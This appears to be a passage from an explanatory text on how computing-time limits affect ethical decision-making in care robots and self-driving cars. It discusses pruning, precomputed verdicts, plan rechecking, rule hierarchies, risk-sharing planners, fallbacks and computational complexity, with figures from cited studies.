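| Way of saving time | Computing time | Robot's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the five moves that delay the tea most | 0.50 s | Pass on the right | Catches her frame |
| Look 4 seconds ahead instead of 5 | 0.48 s | Pass on the left | Hits the man |
| Leave the frame out of the model, which halves the time per move | 0.30 s | Pass on the right | Catches her frame |

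In the first case, the robot never considers the alcove. In the second, it detects the man a second later, but by then it is beside the resident and can't back up. In the second and third cases, the robot's records would show that it looked for a harmless move, found one and took it, so an inspector who read only the records would find nothing wrong.

The designer could prune more carefully. Many of the 27 bad moves are probably near-copies of each other, and dropping five of those would have done no harm. A second processor would also solve the problem, because each processor could judge 15 moves in 0.3 seconds.

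Rare harms are harder to detect with so few simulations. Even if the robot spent all 25 on a single move and varied how people behave, a collision with a 1% chance would appear at least once only 22% of the time. The designer may therefore want a measure of risk that is quicker to calculate, but the choice of measure also affects the verdict. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) ranked the same car trajectories by several measures, including the expected violation and the worst case, and found no trajectory that was best under all of them.

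### Working out verdicts in advance

A computer can calculate moral verdicts in advance, even if that takes all night, so that a robot can look them up instantly when it has to act. Policies and shields both work this way. The simplest version is a table with one verdict for every situation, but its size doubles with each yes-or-no fact used to describe the situation. With 30 facts, the table has about a billion rows and takes up about a gigabyte at one byte per row. With 40 facts, it takes up about a terabyte.

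*Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms* (Stenseke and Balkenius, 2022) measured the saving in computation in a toy simulation. Each agent made 300 decisions across ten situations, each with several actions whose consequences scored between −40 and 40. One agent tried every action in a situation, then compared all the scores whenever that situation came up again. A second took the first action it found with a good enough score, which was faster than the first agent's method but gave worse results. A third searched like the first but stored the best action as a rule, and it did as well as the first with a twentieth of the computing steps.

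All three agents learned what actions do by trying them, including actions that scored −40. A care robot would have to learn this in a simulator.

A robot that relies on stored moral verdicts will most likely err by applying an old one to a new situation. Once the third agent has a rule, it never reconsiders the other actions. A care robot with the stored rule "pass residents on the right" would keep following it after a resident started using a walking frame. The designer can reduce this risk by storing the facts each verdict depends on, so that a change in any of them cancels the verdict.

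### Slow planning with a fast check

The robot can also plan slowly while an ethical governor or shield checks each action. This check may be fast, as with the SLEEC enforcer, but it can approve every step of a plan that no longer makes sense. For example, if a resident withdraws her consent to share her exercise data while the robot is on its way to deliver it, every move along the corridor is still permitted. The system therefore has to recheck the plan when the facts change, and doing so after every action is slow.

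Hayshi, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *A New Planning Agent Architecture that Efficiently Integrates an Online Planner*, studied this problem with software that moves personal data between seven servers, some of them outside the EU. The planner generates plans one at a time, lowest cost first, and sends each to a legal checker until enough have passed or no plans are left. An ethical checker then picks the best legal plan using six ranked criteria, with technical safety first. If a server fails or a user changes a permission during a transfer, the planner makes new plans and the checkers assess them.

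Hayashi and colleagues compared three arrangements. In the first, the checkers re-examine the plans after every action and fetch each fact they need from the planner. In the second, they keep their own copies of all the facts. In the third, they keep copies of only the facts that matter to their rules, and they re-examine the plans after a successful action only if it changed one of those facts. When the system observes a change from outside, it still makes and checks new plans. In the slowest scenario, a user twice withdraws permission to take an item of data out of the EU.

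| Scenario | Measure | Ask for every fact | Copy all facts | Copy relevant facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | Computing time | 1.38 s | 1.37 s | 0.46 s |
| No changes | Messages | 16,916 | 84 | 25 |
| Two permissions withdrawn | Computing time | 86.0 s | 86.0 s | 49.7 s |
| Two permissions withdrawn | Messages | 92,655 | 337 | 73 |

These are total processor times for a whole scenario on a MacBook Air with an M2 chip, not times per decision. They exclude communication time, because all three programs ran on one computer. If the checkers were on separate servers and each message took a millisecond, communication would add 93 seconds to the slowest scenario under the first arrangement and less than a tenth of a second under the third.

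Both ways of saving time can change the verdict. If the designer omits a relevant fact from the list, the checkers will leave an outdated verdict in place. The planner generates at most 16 plans, starting with the lowest-cost one, so the ethical checker never receives a better plan ranked seventeenth. Hayshi and colleagues recognise this limit and suggest choosing plans from several points of view instead of by cost alone.

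### Replanning over a short horizon

A self-driving car can't spend 50 seconds on a plan. It usually plans a short stretch of driving, carries out the first part, then plans again with fresh data. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Veer, Leung et al., 2022) combines this method with ranked rules. For driving, the rules are, from highest to lowest priority: don't collide, don't cross a solid lane line, don't cross a dashed one, end up pointing along the lane, drive no slower than 2 metres a second, and drive no faster than 15 metres a second.

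A trajectory can obey or break these six rules in 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and in the worst case a planner would have to run a separate search for each combination. Veer and colleagues replace these searches with one score that preserves the ranking:

$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(a^{N-i+1}\,\text{step}(\rho_i)+\frac{\rho_i}{N}\Big).$$

$N$ is the number of rules, and $\rho_i$ is the margin by which the trajectory obeys rule $i$, which is negative if it breaks the rule. The step is 1 if the rule is obeyed and 0 if it is broken, and $a$ is slightly more than 2. With three rules and $a=2.01$, obeying only the top rule earns 8.12, while obeying only the two lower ones earns 4.04 + 2.01 = 6.05. The limits on the margins mean they can change this difference of 2.07 by at most 2.01, so obeying the lower rules can never outweigh obeying the top one.

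The planner then works in two stages. A graphics processor builds 6⁵ = 7,776 rough trajectories from six combinations of steering and acceleration, and takes under 0.04 seconds to pick the one with the highest score. A second program improves that trajectory in up to ten small steps. Parallel hardware can evidently let a planner consider far more than 25 candidates if the simulation is simple enough.

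In simulation, a car approaching a stationary vehicle too fast to stop moved into the next lane if there was a gap and onto the shoulder if there wasn't. A slower car stopped, because driving too slowly is a lesser violation than crossing a line.

The planner took between 0.091 and 0.105 seconds on average in each of six scenarios, running on a desktop computer with an AMD Threadripper Pro processor and an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card. At one intersection the median was 0.090 seconds and the slowest decision took 0.133 seconds. The planner would therefore have met a deadline of 0.15 seconds every time in these runs, but would sometimes have missed a deadline of 0.1 seconds. Veer and colleagues report one run per scenario. These times exclude perception and the prediction of other cars' movements, which the planner received ready-made.

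The obvious moral risk with this method is missing a harm just beyond the horizon, as the robot with the tea did. Less obviously, Veer and colleagues' shortcut can rank a trajectory that narrowly breaks the top rule above one that obeys it. The second stage needs a smooth score, so they replace the step with a steep curve, but their proof covers only the version with the step. With the steepness they use to illustrate the score, a trajectory that breaks the top rule by a margin of 0.01 and comfortably obeys the two lower ones scores about 9.5, while one that obeys only the top rule scores about 8.1. This probably does little damage here, because the collision rule protects a zone of 10 by 4 metres around each car, and a tiny intrusion into that zone is not a crash. A rule against touching a resident would need a similar buffer.

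### Stopping the search at any moment

An *anytime algorithm* keeps the best answer it has found so far and improves it for as long as it has time. Veer and colleagues' planner comes close to this because it has a complete trajectory after the first stage and could stop after any of the ten improvements.

The verdict of such a search depends on the order in which it examines the options. If the robot with the tea starts with the fastest routes, it will run out of time before it considers the alcove. *A Risk and Comfort Optimizing Motion Planning Scheme for Merging Scenarios* (2019) describes a simulated car that can merge ahead of another vehicle, merge into a gap behind it, or stop gently at the yield line. On an Intel Xeon processor, the two merges took an average of 2.8 and 3.5 milliseconds to plan. Stopping, the cautious option, took 16 milliseconds because the planner works it out only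 after it has explored the merges. These times fit easily into 100 milliseconds, but with a tighter deadline the car could run out of time before it had a plan for stopping. An anytime search for a care robot should therefore start from the most cautious action and then look for something better.

If the search stops before it has finished checking a plan for harm, the robot should treat the plan as impermissible. Otherwise, plans that take longer to check would be more likely to be approved.

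### Sharing out risk on the road

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, also plan a new trajectory at every time step, but their planner accounts for the risk to everyone on the road. It generates many possible trajectories, and for each one it multiplies the probability of hitting a given road user by the expected harm. The probability comes from a neural network's forecast of how the others will move. The harm, between 0 and 1, comes from a formula based on speeds, masses, the collision angle and the part of the vehicle involved. The researchers leave out age and gender on ethical grounds.

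The planner then combines the risks into a cost:

$$J_{\text{risk}}=w_BJ_B+w_EJ_E+w_MJ_M-w_BJ_R.$$

$J_B$ is the average risk, $J_E$ is the average difference between any two people's risks, and $J_M$ is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. $J_R$ reduces the weight of risks to people who are responsible for them, for example by breaking traffic rules. Each $w$ is a weight. Suppose one trajectory gives the passenger, a cyclist and another driver risks of 0.01, 0.07 and 0.01, and a second gives each of them a risk of 0.04. The average risk rises from 0.03 to 0.04, but the average difference falls from 0.04 to zero. If $J_B$ and $J_E$ have equal weights and the other terms are the same for both trajectories, the car takes the second.

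The planner reduces the risk of colliding with a given person to its highest value along the trajectory, because the risks at successive moments are not independent. Ten seconds close to a cyclist therefore count no more than one second at the same distance. Responsibility is even harder to assess quickly. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that a careless pedestrian differs from one who runs into the road to escape an attacker, and that a car has limited information about such circumstances.

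Geisslinger and colleagues used 2,000 simulated scenarios to compare the planner with a selfish one, which minimises only the car's own risk, and one that ignores risk. Among the 100 highest risks in each group, those to pedestrians and cyclists were much lower than under the selfish planner, while those to the car were similar. The accidents in the simulation gave weaker support, since pedestrians and cyclists suffered similar total harm under both planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of accidents. They left responsibility out of the comparison because the simulated road users did not react to the car.

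The paper doesn't report the time per decision or the computer used. The published code, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, comes with an estimate of about 48 hours to run all 2,000 scenarios, ten at a time, with a graphics processor. That is roughly 14 minutes per scenario. Because each scenario contains many decisions and the program also saves large log files, this figure doesn't show whether the planner would meet a deadline on the road.

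*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) argues that most planners calculate risk from the car's point of view, although the risk may differ from each road user's. Its planner can switch between these perspectives. If each perspective needed its own simulation, a planner with time for 25 simulations could compare only six moves from the perspectives of four road users.

### When stopping does harm

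All of these methods sometimes reach the deadline without finding a permitted action, so the robot needs a fallback. Designers often choose stopping. *R-HTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) compares an agent that stops when it finds that it is violating its built-in directives with one that changes its plan and looks for another way to do its task. Neither kind of agent broke a directive in the tests. But if the directives don't cover a person who is waiting for help, a robot can comply with them by stopping even if that person is harmed.

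Stopping isn't always safe, because a stationary robot can block a fire escape or leave a resident on the floor. Moving to a standard position isn't always safe either. An engineer may program a robot arm to return to a "safe pose" whenever the estimated risk is high, but if the arm is supporting a resident's back as she sits up, this would let her fall. Staff therefore need to judge whether each fallback is morally acceptable in the situations where the robot may use it. They can do this in advance, because a robot needs only a few fallbacks. In an open corridor, it could stop. In the fire escape passage, it could continue to the far end if the treatment room is empty. If someone is leaning on it, it could hold still and call a nurse.

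Geisslinger and colleagues build this judgment into the planner, which sorts trajectories into four levels of validity and always picks from the highest level available. If every trajectory exceeds the maximum acceptable risk, the car ignores speed and comfort and takes the one with the lowest risk cost. Stopping is then one of the candidates. A car that refused all risk would face the freezing robot problem, in which a robot in a crowd finds no safe path and stays where it is.

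The robot also has to start the fallback early enough. If it is moving at 1 metre per second, may take up to a second to react and needs 0.4 metres to brake, it needs 1.4 metres of clear floor ahead. With less than that, it may hit someone even though stopping was the right decision.

### What no computer can work out quickly

Faster hardware helps with many of these problems, but some grow too quickly for hardware to keep up. Suppose several residents ask for help at once and the requests affect each other, so the robot has to compare every set of requests it could accept. If it has time for 25 simulations, one per set, it can handle four requests, which give 2⁴ = 16 sets, but not five, which give 32. A computer a thousand times faster could handle 14 requests.

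*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) applies this kind of analysis to moral theories. A problem is *tractable* if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, such as its square or cube. It is *intractable* if the steps grow exponentially or faster, as with the sets of requests. Stenseke finds that consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics all lead to intractable problems, especially if the machine must find the best answer. Consequentialist machines must search combinations of actions and infer causes from uncertain evidence. Rule-following machines must reason logically about general rules and interpret their wording, and virtuous machines must learn from examples. Some of the problems are *undecidable*, meaning that no program can solve every case however long it runs. Stenseke concludes that perfect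 moral machines are impossible.

Despite these results, a care robot may still be able to decide in time whether to enter a bathroom. The results describe how the work grows in the hardest cases, and a care home may never have more than four requests at once. They also depend on how the researcher states the problem. Stenseke and Balkenius note that one earlier analysis found that both consequentialism and deontology need exponential time in the worst case, while Lindner and colleagues found that checking a plan against deontological rules takes time proportional to its length. A robot also seldom needs the best possible action. Veer and colleagues avoid the 64 searches by accepting a good trajectory that may not be the best.

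A tractable problem can still take too long to solve. Judging moves one at a time is highly tractable, since twice as many moves take only twice as long, but the robot with the tea still missed its deadline at the twenty-sixth move. Stenseke and Balkenius also suggest that in a real machine, moral reasoning may take very little time compared with sensing and training. The simulated robot arm with the forbidden square, for example, spent far longer planning each push than applying the law.
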